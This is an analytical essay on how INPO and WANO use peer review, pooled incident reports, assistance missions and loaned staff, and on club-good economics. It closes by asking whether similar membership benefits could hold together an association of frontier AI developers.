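# Membership benefits in nuclear peer review, and whether they could hold an association of AI developers together

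## INPO, WANO and the idea of a club good

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a not-for-profit company in Atlanta, Georgia, through which the utilities that run US nuclear power plants inspect and help one another. They founded it in December 1979, after an accident earlier that year damaged the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work worldwide. Operators created it in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, they modelled many of its programmes on INPO's.

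INPO and WANO hold their members to standards that the industry has written for itself, and these often require more than the law does. Neither body is a regulator in the legal sense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses American plants and checks that they obey the law.

INPO describes how it works in its chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, and it now has 22 members. Suppliers can also take part in its programmes. WANO has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, one of four regional centres, so a single team usually visits American plants for both organisations.

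INPO's members fund most of its operating budget of about $110 million through dues. Its board, which consists largely of the chief executives of member utilities, approves the dues each year, and a company's share depends on how many plant sites and reactors it has. Members also supply staff. About 305 of INPO's roughly 375 staff are permanent, and the rest are on loan from member companies, typically for 18 to 24 months. INPO expected the industry to supply another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

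Much of that effort goes into peer review, in which a team drawn largely from other members judges a plant against the industry's own standards. WANO reviews a plant about every four years and follows up two years after each review, according to WANO's *peer review*. Teams have usually had 15 to 25 people. Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, said in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that they stay for two or three weeks. They examine technical departments such as operations, maintenance and radiological protection, as well as leadership and safety culture. They also watch operating crews deal with simulated emergencies and, where the timing allows, observe refuelling outages and start-ups. The plant then gets a report on its strengths and the gaps it should close. INPO also gives each American plant an overall score from 1 to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the results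 at an exit meeting.

The results are confidential, and members may not circulate INPO's reports outside their own organisations. Engkvist gave the usual reason, which is that people at a plant will talk openly about its weaknesses only if the discussion does not become public or bring in the regulator. The process is still demanding. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told the journalist Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that it is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

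Utilities pay for the inspections, lend staff to them and open their plants to engineers from companies that compete with them in some places. Economists have a fairly well-developed account of why a firm might agree to this, which starts with the kinds of good an association can produce.

### Private, public and club goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep people out. A sandwich is both, which makes it a private good. A public good, such as national defence, is neither. Many people can use it at once, and the supplier can't practically keep anyone from using it.

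In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan set out to explain goods that are neither purely private nor purely public. One of his opening examples was the swimming pool, which rich households own privately and households with less money share. In the usage that grew out of that article, a club good is a benefit that many members can use at once and that they can keep non-members from using, such as a golf course that isn't crowded.

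INPO and WANO produce more than one kind of good. Their pooled incident reports are a club good, since any number of engineers can read the same report and a members-only website keeps outsiders from seeing it. Within the industry, public confidence in nuclear power is a public good, because a company that does nothing for safety still benefits from it. Assistance missions, in which outside experts visit a plant to help with a problem, are less clearly a club good, because an expert who spends a week at one plant is not available to another. INPO rations these visits by giving priority to the weaker plants.

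Public goods invite free riders, firms that benefit from a shared effort without contributing to it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that a common interest is therefore not enough to make a large group act, because each member can reason that the outcome will be much the same whether or not it does its part. The group also needs either compulsion or a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether each member contributes. On this view, a shared fear of another Three Mile Island does not explain why every utility pays for INPO. It may explain some of it, since Olson's argument applies most strongly to large groups, and among 22 utilities the others would notice if one dropped out. A club good can serve as a selective incentive because the association can withhold it from firms that do not cooperate.

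The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash have applied this theory to voluntary industry programmes, mostly environmental ones. Buchanan's clubs produce something for their own members, whereas a voluntary programme, as Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out in *Green Clubs*, uses a club good to persuade its members to produce something for everybody else, such as cleaner air. The club good is a brand that only participants may use. Customers and regulators cannot easily see how carefully a factory handles its waste, so a credible label is worth having. Members' main cost is usually meeting the programme's obligations rather than paying dues, which gives them a reason to join and then slack off. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions as ways to prevent this.

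Some evidence suggests that such clubs change what firms do. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, an earlier paper, Potoski and Prakash compared about 3,700 American facilities that fall under the Clean Air Act. They concluded that facilities certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, complied with the law better than they would have without certification. Their analysis allowed for past compliance and for the possibility that better-run facilities are more likely to join. Still, it compared firms that chose to join with firms that did not, and Potoski and Prakash had no direct evidence of why certification helped.

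INPO fits their model only in part. It audits its members and can sanction them, up to suspending their membership. But it keeps its scores secret, so a well-run plant has no rating to show its customers, and membership doesn't distinguish an operator because every American operator belongs. The reputation that matters most is that of the whole industry, and as Potoski and Prakash note, nobody can exclude a firm from the benefits of its own industry's good reputation. If an excludable benefit keeps utilities in INPO, it is more likely to be the information and expert help than the brand.

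### When a firm stays

Each firm can weigh all this up in a single comparison. It stays in the association if the value of being in, less the dues and the cost of scrutiny, exceeds the value of being out. In symbols:

B − D − S > O

Here B is what membership is worth before any costs, D is the dues and S is the cost of scrutiny. S covers hosting the inspectors, lending staff, fixing what the inspectors find and running the risk of an embarrassing result. O is the value of being outside, which is rarely zero. An outsider still gets whatever leaks to it free (L). It can also replace some of the rest by buying a substitute or doing the work itself (A, after subtracting what that costs). So O = L + A, and the condition becomes:

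B − L − A > D + S

The left-hand side is the exclusion cost, which is what a firm loses by being outside the association, after counting what it can still get elsewhere. A public good adds the same amount to B and L, so it cancels out. This is a short form of Olson's argument.

INPO's budget is about $5 million a year per member, although owners of many reactors pay more than owners of one. Jeff Place, an executive vice president at INPO, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram, an emergency reactor shutdown, costs roughly $10 million. If that is right, preventing one such shutdown every two years would cover the average member's dues, provided that the firm would not have prevented it on its own. However, the estimate comes from an interested party, and the comparison leaves out S, which may well be larger than the dues, as it is in the programmes that Potoski and Prakash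 describe.

The condition yields four tests for any benefit that an association hopes to use as leverage over its members. The most basic is whether the benefit is valuable, because if B is small, the other three hardly matter. Preventing scrams easily passes this test, since each scram costs $10 million.

It also matters whether the association can keep its benefits from outsiders, that is, whether L is small. INPO can put its event reports behind a login, but outsiders can still learn general good practice. Aalo Atomics, a start-up developing small reactors, has not committed to INPO's framework, but one of its advisers told Camacho that the company would keep using INPO's best practices in the meantime.

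Even a valuable and well-guarded benefit gives a firm little reason to stay a member if the firm can get something nearly as good elsewhere. A is large in that case. The NRC publishes the event reports that plants must file, so an operator outside INPO could still learn something about what goes wrong at other plants. It would have more trouble replacing a review team of engineers who run the same kind of reactor somewhere else.

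The remaining test is whether the association can withhold the benefit without harming its own members. The condition has so far assumed that a firm outside the association goes without the benefit. But if withholding it harms the other members, they will be tempted to keep supplying it. If they do, L rises back towards B and the threat of exclusion is empty. This is a serious problem for nuclear operators. Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that INPO helps plants around the globe in large part to "de-risk" poor performance that could affect other stations, especially those it is responsible for. Cutting off a struggling plant would punish its owner, but it would also raise the odds of an accident that would harm the other members too.

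For safety benefits, then, the tests of value and harm tend to conflict. The better a piece of information is at preventing accidents, the more a member stands to lose without it, and the more dangerous it is to withhold it from anyone.

Utilities also have reasons besides the benefits to stay in INPO and heed its advice. The NRC can enforce a plant's licence, and if INPO knows of a breach of federal rules that a utility has failed to report, it makes sure the NRC finds out. The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect members' premiums. Chief executives see the confidential ratings of their own plants and may have to answer for poor performance to INPO's board, which includes other chief executives. All plants also share one reputation. Engkvist described operators as "hostages of each other" and recalled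 that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, plans to extend the lives of German reactors changed overnight. These pressures make it hard to measure the effect of the benefits alone. No American operator has stayed outside INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Camacho mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO's work with reducing unexpected shutdowns, but that finding covers all of INPO's work, including inspections.

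Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to form associations such as the Frontier Model Forum. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) looks to nuclear power and aviation for lessons that might apply to them. It is unclear whether such an association could offer a leading developer a benefit that would be painful to lose, such as information about attackers, safety research or incident reports, given how much of it non-members could get anyway and how much the developer could produce itself. If it could, it is also unclear whether withholding that benefit would be wise.

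## Pooled reports of incidents and near misses

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to a steam generator, the equipment that carries heat away from the reactor. The reactor's cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open, so coolant kept escaping. Confusingly, the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the cooling system's pressure, rose while the pressure fell. The operators apparently relied on that level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

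Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours. According to the official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the water running. The commission expected the accident to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, even if the owner could repair the plant.

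More than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that a repeat of the 1977 Davis-Besse event at full power would quite possibly uncover the core and damage the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the event, but neither told other utilities what operators should do in that situation. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the Kemeny Commission found that the company had not informed its customers. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, later defended the Three Mile Island operators in his article *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

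The industry had the information it needed, but nobody was responsible for getting it to the people in the control rooms. INPO took on that responsibility. It collects what the industry calls operating experience, which means reports of events, failures and near misses at plants, along with the lessons drawn from them.

### From one plant's event to everyone's lesson

If a relief valve sticks open at an American plant, the plant should enter the event in INPO's database, the Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS), according to INPO's chapter of the NRC's national report. If the event calls for prompt reporting, the plant has six business days after discovering it to submit a tentative record. The deadline is roughly 30 days for less urgent events, and routine events need a complete, final record within 90 days. Plants share even the tentative records with other members, who can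 start checking their own valves before the analysis is finished.

INPO's staff then screen the report and judge how significant the event is. Jeff Place of INPO told Gallier that AI tags each incoming event by keyword, which makes trends easier to follow. INPO also collects event reports from the other members of WANO's Atlanta centre, passes them on to WANO, and receives reports from the rest of the world in return.

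If the lesson applies widely, INPO sends it out as an INPO Event Report at one of four levels. WANO publishes its own series of reports for members worldwide.

| Report | What it contains | What plants should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| INPO Level 1 | Recommendations after significant events, or on a critically important issue or an adverse trend | Compliance is mandatory |
| INPO Level 2 | Recommendations on an area of concern that applies widely | Compliance is mandatory |
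| INPO Level 3 | News of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act as appropriate |
| INPO Level 4 | Analysis of a trend in equipment failures, human errors or other problems | Review it and act as appropriate |
| WANO Significant Operating Experience Report | Main causes of significant events or trends, with recommendations | Implement the recommendations |
| WANO Significant Event Report | In-depth analysis of significant events | Review the lessons and act where they apply |
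| WANO Just-in-Time Report | A briefing sheet on past problems with a particular task | Discuss it before starting the task |
| WANO Hot Topic | A short summary of a trend or event, with tools such as assessment guides | Use it as needed |

At its next visit, INPO checks whether a plant's response to the Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations has worked, and WANO's peer review teams do the same for Significant Operating Experience Reports. Visits come about every two years, so a manager who ignores a recommendation can expect questions about it fairly soon.

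Some reports start from a pattern across many plants instead of a single event. In 2017 and 2018, for example, INPO sent teams of one INPO fuel specialist and two people from other companies to plants where fuel rods had recently failed. INPO published the causes they found in a trend report in mid-2018, and in 2019 it issued a Level 2 report that set a new standard for preventing failures caused by loose debris. INPO also credits Level 1 reports from the mid-2010s with reversing bad trends in engineering and reactor operation. That may be right, but INPO tends to issue such reports when results are unusually poor, and results would probably improve somewhat after a bad spell anyway.

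### The databases and who can see them

Soon after its founding, INPO set up its first system for spreading lessons, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN). It later ran a database of equipment failures called the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX), which became the Consolidated Event System (ICES) and then IRIS. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) reports that ICES listed more than a million devices, about 140,000 of which counted as key components. The size matters because a good pump or valve seldom fails, so one plant's records may contain too few failures to estimate the failure rate.

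INPO treats these data as the property of its members. Idaho National Laboratory, which analyses reactor data for the NRC, receives failure records every quarter under a contract between the NRC and INPO. *US Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2017) explains that the NRC may publish industry averages but not failures at a particular plant. The government paid for the NRC's *Reliability and Availability Data System (RADS)*, software that estimates how often components fail, but because it contains INPO's data, the NRC gives it only to its own staff and to plant owners who belong to INPO. The laboratory has also offered a public calculator that does not use INPO's data. A licensed operator that left INPO would therefore lose access to RADS as well as to INPO's own website.

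Besides the results of each plant's evaluations, INPO withholds information about individual employees and power markets from its members. It expects members to use what they learn to run their plants better, not to gain a competitive advantage. INPO's strategy is to give WANO all its event reports, but it has had to share less in recent years because American export controls have become more complex.

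Excluding outsiders does not stop members from free riding. Once a company has joined, it can read other members' reports with little effort, while writing its own takes staff time and may be embarrassing. St. Germain noted in 2017 that every utility supplied the data needed for one of the NRC's safety indicators, but that some supplied much more than others. The raw records were also so inconsistent that the laboratory's engineers had to reclassify the failures. The regulator required the data that every utility supplied, which suggests that the pool depended partly on the NRC's authority. INPO has since narrowed the gap. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that for about three years all the stations INPO deals with, including those abroad, had reported the same data.

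### What outsiders can read

An operator without access to INPO's database would still have many public reports to read. Federal rules require American plants to notify the NRC immediately of certain events and to send a detailed licensee event report within 60 days of a significant one. The NRC puts these on its public website unless they contain sensitive security information, and anyone can search the event reports back to 1980. It also sends notices to operators when a problem could affect more than one plant. Idaho National Laboratory publishes regular studies of fires, losses of outside power and the reliability of pumps, valves and emergency generators. Some of these studies use INPO's records in averaged form, so operators without access to the database still get some of its benefit.

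The NRC's studies of what triggers unplanned reactor shutdowns rely on public licensee event reports as their only source of data on those events.

Two intergovernmental bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency, jointly run another system, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. According to the IAEA, countries submit reports that describe an event, analyse its cause and give the lessons learned, and each country names the people responsible for sending in reports and passing them on. The IAEA's guide to the system, by Bilic Zabric and Zahradka, lists regulators, utilities, equipment makers, research institutes and technical universities among its intended users. Access depends on working in the industry in a participating country, so an operator outside WANO would probably qualify. But it would not find very much. PreventionWeb's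 *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system* says countries submitted 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, which is about 80 a year for all the participating countries together.

Outsiders mostly miss the minor events and equipment failures that IRIS collects but plants do not have to report to the NRC. These matter because serious events are now so rare that operators could learn very little from them alone. Between 2007 and 2023, only two events at American commercial reactors met the NRC's criteria for an abnormal occurrence, the category that it reports to Congress. One was a fire at Fort Calhoun after workers had replaced an electrical breaker improperly, and the other was a failed cooling valve at Browns Ferry. The NRC has kept its own database of lower-level events since 2010, but it built the database mainly for its staff.

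Outsiders also don't get to see accounts of what went well. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* points out that INPO collects solutions and good practices as well as problems, whereas the NRC mainly shares information about problems. The group, a frequent critic of the industry, could not cite any INPO report as an example because INPO keeps its reports secret.

The NRC's behaviour is perhaps the best evidence that the open sources are not a full substitute. It already receives every report the law requires, yet in December 2021 it agreed to pay INPO $430,873 for access to IRIS over several years. The award notice (NRC, 2021) describes a sole-source contract, meaning that the agency did not invite rival bids. Researchers working for the NRC continue to use both kinds of record. Liu, Ma and Lane, for example, reviewed the licensee event reports and IRIS to study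 failures in digital control systems, a subject on which operating experience is limited.

### Evidence that plants learn from each other

Showing that this sharing improves performance is harder than showing that operators value it. Every American operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no American non-members to compare them with and have had to look at how performance changed over time or differed between countries.

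Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, compared reactors in the United States and France. They found that experience significantly affected how well plants ran, and that the structure of the industry influenced how much plants gained from it. American performance suffered because the country had several types of water-cooled reactor and relatively few sites with more than one unit. This suggests that lessons pass most easily between similar reactors at the same site. An association has a harder task because it has to carry lessons between companies and between designs. However, Lester and McCabe studied accumulated experience, so their result does not show how much written reports can help when reactors differ in site or design.

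A later study looked directly at the years around INPO's founding. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, collected data on 47 American plants from 1976 to 1991. They split each plant's history into periods of continuous running, 5,349 in all, and noted whether each ended in a planned or an unplanned shutdown. They then estimated the risk that a plant which had been running for t days would have an unplanned shutdown at that point:

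h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + bx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk that all the plants share, and a is a number for one plant in one period. x stands for other factors that affect the risk, such as the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous shutdown, and b for the size of their effects. If a falls from one period to the next, the plant has become less likely to shut down unexpectedly, after allowing for those other factors. Averaging the change in a over all the plants and taking the exponential gives the change in risk for the group.

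After the accident, the chance of an unplanned shutdown on a given day of running fell by roughly half. It was 0.80 times its earlier level in 1980–1985 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.87) and 0.51 times that level in 1986–1991 (0.46 to 0.56).

The reforms after Three Mile Island plausibly deserve some of the credit, for two reasons. Most of the fall came after 1985, when these plants were entering or well into their second decade and improvement from experience alone would normally be slowing down. The fall also came mainly from the plants with the highest risk before the accident. Of the 15 riskiest, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 least risky. David and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that lagging plants copied methods that better plants already used.

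But they could not separate INPO's work from the NRC's, let alone the effect of incident reports from that of inspections or training. The NRC was monitoring plants much more closely in these years, which led to some shutdowns lasting several years in the late 1980s. Utilities were also spending heavily on training, and went from 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 to 71 by 1988. Any of these could have produced much of the improvement.

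Unplanned shutdowns are an imperfect measure of safety. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the reactor with the lowest risk was the other one at that site, which had the same cooling system valve flaw as the reactor that melted.

International comparisons don't settle the question either. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) found that American plants are substantially more reliable than those in other highly developed economies. The sale of American plants to companies that compete in wholesale electricity markets explains part of the improvement in the United States over time, but something else must explain the gap between countries. INPO is a reasonable candidate. Its reports are a less likely explanation, because foreign operators get similar ones through WANO. If INPO does account for some of the gap, its closer supervision of what plants do with the reports may matter more.

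### A member that did not act

The same study suggests that access to information is not enough to make all plants equally safe. In 1986–1991, after years in which every plant could read the same reports, the riskiest plant was still more than eight times as likely to have an unplanned shutdown as the safest. Reactors that one utility ran on one site usually had similar records, while apparently similar reactors under different owners could have very different ones. David and colleagues thought the quality of management was a likely cause.

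The best-known example is Davis-Besse, where workers found a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel in March 2002. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten into the steel until only a thin inner lining held back the coolant. The NRC had already written to operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988, and the plant's owner belonged to INPO, so its engineers also had access to the industry's reports. They had seen deposits of the acid on the lid during earlier shutdowns but had not fully removed them or traced them to their source. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

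The lesson from Davis-Besse in 1977 did not reach another plant. In 2002 the relevant lesson was available, but Davis-Besse failed to act on it, and INPO's evaluations had not made it do so. INPO responded by adding more inspection. In 2003, after several cases in which leaks corroded reactor cooling systems, it began sending teams to plants specifically to review how they dealt with such problems, according to INPO's account in the NRC's report.

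Long shutdowns of this kind have been fairly common. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (2006) counted 51 outages of more than a year at 41 American reactors. The group blamed owners for not finding and fixing problems in time, and the NRC for not noticing. It is hard to know how many of those owners already had a relevant warning on file, but more reports would not have helped owners that already had one.

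### A language model for the nuclear industry

Even a conscientious engineer may struggle to find the right report among more than 40 years of them. INPO is trying to make this easier. Place told Gallier that INPO was working on a large language model for the nuclear industry with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The model will draw on INPO's data, research and information from EPRI and the NEI, and the NRC's document library. The partners plan to offer it to the whole American industry, and then to the foreign members of WANO's Atlanta centre. Place thought it could be a "game-changer" for passing on knowledge.

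If it works, the model should make membership more valuable. An engineer who noticed an odd vibration in a pump could describe it in ordinary words and find out which plants had seen it before and what they did. Answering such questions requires records of minor faults and successful repairs, few of which are public. A newcomer could buy an equally good language model, but not INPO's archive.

The same technology makes the public record more useful, though. Most of the NRC's library is open to anyone, and a company outside INPO could have a commercial model search every licensee event report since 1980. That model could cheaply do much of the reading and sorting that used to be a reason to rely on INPO's analysts. So the technology makes the pool harder to replace only to the extent that the closed records contain answers that the open ones do not. They probably do for minor equipment faults,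 but the difference may be small for serious accidents, which the NRC documents at length.

The archive's value to newcomers also depends on what they are building, because nearly all of it concerns large water-cooled reactors. Place argued that much of it will still apply to new designs, because their turbines, pumps and other non-nuclear equipment are often similar and people make mistakes at any plant. That seems right for the equipment, but a company with an unusual reactor would find less about the reactor itself.

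### How much an operator would lose

The pool easily passes the test of value, although it is worth less in an ordinary year than one might expect. David and colleagues estimated that the 27 plants whose risk fell significantly together lost 125 fewer days a year to unplanned shutdowns. This saved about $48 million a year in replacement power at the prices of the time. INPO's entire budget in 1985 was $44 million, so the saving would only slightly exceed its costs even if INPO deserved all the credit, which it doesn't. Another 19 plants in the study lost more days than before. The case for the pool rests mainly on preventing accidents. By the Kemeny Commission's lowest estimate, Three Mile Island cost more than 20 times INPO's 1985 budget.

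INPO can also keep the detailed records from outsiders, and has done so for decades, even where the government holds copies. The information that becomes public is mostly averages and general lessons. The test of substitutes gives a more mixed result, because anyone can read about the serious events, but reports of minor ones are hard to get elsewhere. Losing access would also hurt some companies more than others. An owner of a single reactor depends far more on other companies' experience than an owner of many similar reactors, which produces a lot of its own. If Lester and McCabe are right, experience from similar reactors nearby is also the most useful kind.

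The pool does worst on the test of whether it can be withheld, because withholding reports from one company could put the others at risk. Three Mile Island is an example of what can happen when one plant does not receive another's lesson, and the NRC imposed new requirements on the whole industry after the accident. INPO could in principle keep sending urgent warnings to a company it had shut out, and withhold only the searchable archive and the analysis. That would be safer for everyone else, but the company would still have the part of the pool that matters most for preventing accidents.

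## Assistance missions, loaned staff and benchmarking

Davis-Besse's managers had the warnings they needed before 2002 and did not act on them. A plant in that position needs someone to notice that its performance is declining and to send people who have dealt with the same problem elsewhere. INPO and WANO try to do both by comparing each plant with the others and arranging visits by outside experts. They borrow many of the staff for this work from their members.

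### Comparing plants

Benchmarking means comparing a plant's or company's performance and methods with those of others. It works only if everyone measures the same things, as INPO's stations now do. INPO turns the data into indicators members can look up. Place told Gallier that managers at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina, can compare its three reactors with one another, and that staff at the owner's head office can compare all the company's plants with the rest of the industry.

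A poor performance figure shows managers that they are behind but not how to catch up, so the associations also bring people together to compare methods. WANO's *Industry Working Groups* reports 15 meetings with more than 800 attendees in 2025. WANO has also encouraged members elsewhere to study how plants in its Atlanta region reduced events caused by weaknesses in operators' basic skills.

The same data help the associations spot plants in trouble. Until recently, WANO gave its members detailed feedback mainly through peer reviews every four years. Members felt this was a long wait, its outgoing chairman, Tom Mitchell, told Dalton (2025), in *Global Nuclear Safety Group WANO Rolls Out New Service*. WANO now also checks about 60 indicators for each plant every quarter. Some, such as a growing maintenance backlog, can give early warning of a decline. WANO's software uses machine learning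 on 35 years of peer reviews to predict how a plant's performance will change. By the end of 2025, the system covered more than 400 reactors, according to Dalton (2026), in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*.

INPO sorts stations into four categories by how much attention they need. In January 2026 just under 70 per cent were in "monitoring", the category needing the least attention, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030. WANO has its own engagement categories. According to Kim's *WANO Services to support successful New Nuclear Reactor deployment*, WANO staff review each plant's results together, assign the plant to a category based solely on its performance and then discuss the results with its executives.

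INPO assigns the categories itself, so the share of stations in the lightest one is not an independent measure of safety. Its count of events is somewhat better evidence. In 2020 INPO set a ten-year goal of halving the number of events that could be precursors to more serious ones. Place said the industry had beaten the target every year, but that doesn't show that monitoring caused the fall.

Monitoring also depends on honest and careful reporting by the plants. A team that evaluated one American plant in March 2013 found that its staff had failed to report many failures of critical components, or had misclassified them. The team's notes appear in an annex to 黃 (2013), in *派駐美國核能運轉協會(INPO)擔任連絡工程師*, an account of a posting to INPO by an engineer from Taiwan Power, the utility that ran Taiwan's nuclear plants. (His surname is Huang in English.)

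### From a warning sign to a follow-up visit

INPO calls assistance missions assistance visits, and WANO calls them member support missions. Plants sometimes request them. Naoki Chigusa, WANO's chief executive, told Dalton that members who notice their own figures declining ask for support and for help deciding what to do.

In other cases INPO proposes the assistance. 黃, who worked there for 18 months from September 2011, describes the process at that time. Between evaluations, a senior representative monitored each plant and dealt directly with its top managers. Twice in each cycle, INPO held a meeting where the representative reviewed the plant's results, trends and recent events, and INPO's department managers suggested where help might be useful. INPO then discussed the proposals with the plant.

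The visiting team usually consisted of one INPO employee and one person from another company, and INPO added more people if the job required it. Six months after the visit, INPO checked whether the help had worked.

In January 2013, for example, 黃 joined a mission to Prairie Island, a two-reactor plant in Minnesota. Most of the team seem to have come from plants owned by Exelon, then the largest American nuclear operator, and the rest from other companies. The team interviewed the plant's engineers and managers about how they looked after its most important systems. It advised the plant to investigate more thoroughly why critical components failed and to set a target for reducing these failures. It also recommended better records of installed components and a stronger plan for long-term maintenance.

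INPO placed the worst-performing plants under what it called special focus, which meant an improvement plan, measures of progress and an oversight board. INPO's own board and the industry's chief executives received updates. At that stage, assistance was hard to distinguish from supervision. INPO still tailors its help to each member, and its *Member Services* describes experienced team leads who find the right experts for each plant.

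WANO's missions can draw on a wider range of countries. In July 2021 Chornobyl NPP, which looks after the closed plant in Ukraine, hosted a five-day mission on measuring workers' radiation dose from material inside their bodies (Chornobyl NPP, 2021). The visitors included representatives of three of WANO's regional centres and specialists from Germany and the Czech Republic. For another mission there, on identifying the contents of radioactive waste, WANO invited engineers from plants in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia to explain how they had solved similar problems (Chornobyl NPP, *World Association of Nuclear Operators mission is underway*).

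WANO carried out a record number of missions in 2017, though World Nuclear News' *WANO member support missions achieve record* (2018) does not give the total. The missions covered equipment reliability, radiation protection, human error and the planning of maintenance shutdowns, among other topics. WANO aimed for at least 60 per cent of its technical missions to address weaknesses found in peer reviews, and reached 72 per cent for operating reactors. This probably makes the reviews easier to accept, because a plant that gets a bad result can also get help to fix the weaknesses.

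It is less clear how often the help works. According to 黃, plants generally rated INPO's visits as useful, but in some notable cases a plant did not improve even after INPO stepped in. Good ratings are weak evidence, since managers may appreciate a visit that changes little. He thought that outsiders see problems that insiders miss, but that the determination of a plant's own managers matters most.

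The pandemic was a partial test of whether remote missions work as well as in-person ones. WANO ran remote missions, and the trials got very positive feedback, but its *Year-End Highlights Report 2021* describes them as a temporary solution used only when there was no alternative. If that judgement is right, an association cannot easily run more missions with the same experts by having them work online.

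### Help for new reactors

A company about to start its first reactor has no operating record to monitor, so WANO plans its help around the construction schedule. It assigns the project a representative, who visits the site and draws up a programme of training and missions. Topics include how to recruit and train operators, how shift teams should work together and how to make decisions when equipment deteriorates. About 18 months before the operator first loads fuel, a team checks whether the organisation is getting ready to run the plant. Another team carries out a peer review shortly before loading.

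By November 2023, experts had made 159 new-unit missions to 53 reactors that had started up since 2015, an average of three per reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO urges early membership for SMR projects* (2023). The total had passed 160 by WANO's next general meeting, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *WANO BGM focuses on nuclear excellence*.

The method seems to work for unfamiliar designs too. From 2016 to 2023 WANO supported a high-temperature reactor cooled by gas instead of water. Kim found that this support covered much the same topics as support for a large conventional plant, although the teams spent more time on operators' skills because the reactor was the first of its kind.

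Kim, who works for WANO, credits its services with helping all of these reactors start up safely. They may well have helped, but this is hard to confirm. Every new reactor had a pre-startup review, so there are no unreviewed reactors to compare them with, and serious accidents during start-up would be rare even without WANO's help.

### Staff on loan

Much of this work relies on loaned staff. INPO had about 60 in January 2026. WANO's members usually lend it people for two to three years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *WANO forms partnership with human resource leaders*.

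INPO also lends its own staff. Some run programmes at WANO's London office, and others have helped its Paris centre take on plants that left the Moscow centre because of the war in Ukraine. Place was once on loan to the utility Xcel Energy as vice president of nuclear fleet operations.

A company that lends someone to WANO benefits mainly from what that person learns. In *The benefits of WANO's secondment programme for my organisation*, David Rhoades, chief nuclear officer of Constellation Energy, explains that his company sends promising managers to WANO before promoting them. They return with contacts and with practices that the company can introduce at all its plants, and they are better able to influence industry policy. Rhoades was writing on WANO's website to encourage other members to take part, so he had reason to stress the benefits, but his company does seem to use these loans to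 develop its future leaders.

Taiwan Power's gains were more immediate. Its engineers in Taiwan sent 黃 questions, which he put to INPO's specialists or looked up in its databases. He asked about leaks from spent fuel pools, fire protection for large transformers and a failed insulator that had cut off outside power to an American plant. He also took part in evaluations of several plants and passed INPO's test for liaison engineers, which he considered equivalent to an evaluator's qualification.

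Individuals gain experience they could not easily get at home. Azza Al Hassani, an engineer from the United Arab Emirates, told WANO that she had joined support missions in China and Finland during three years at its London office. She then returned home to help start up the Barakah plant.

Loaned staff bring the association current knowledge of how plants run, but it has to keep replacing them. Ken Ellis, a former managing director of WANO, told Nuclear Engineering International that WANO wanted both permanent and loaned staff because too many loans would lead to rapid turnover.

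The lender has to do without a good engineer or manager. It also has to find a suitable job for that person to come back to, and Constellation starts looking eight months ahead. Families may have to move. 黃 struggled with the language and had little contact with his company. He also got fewer trips to plants than he had hoped, because INPO's managers had limited budgets and gave priority to their own staff and to people on loan from American plants.

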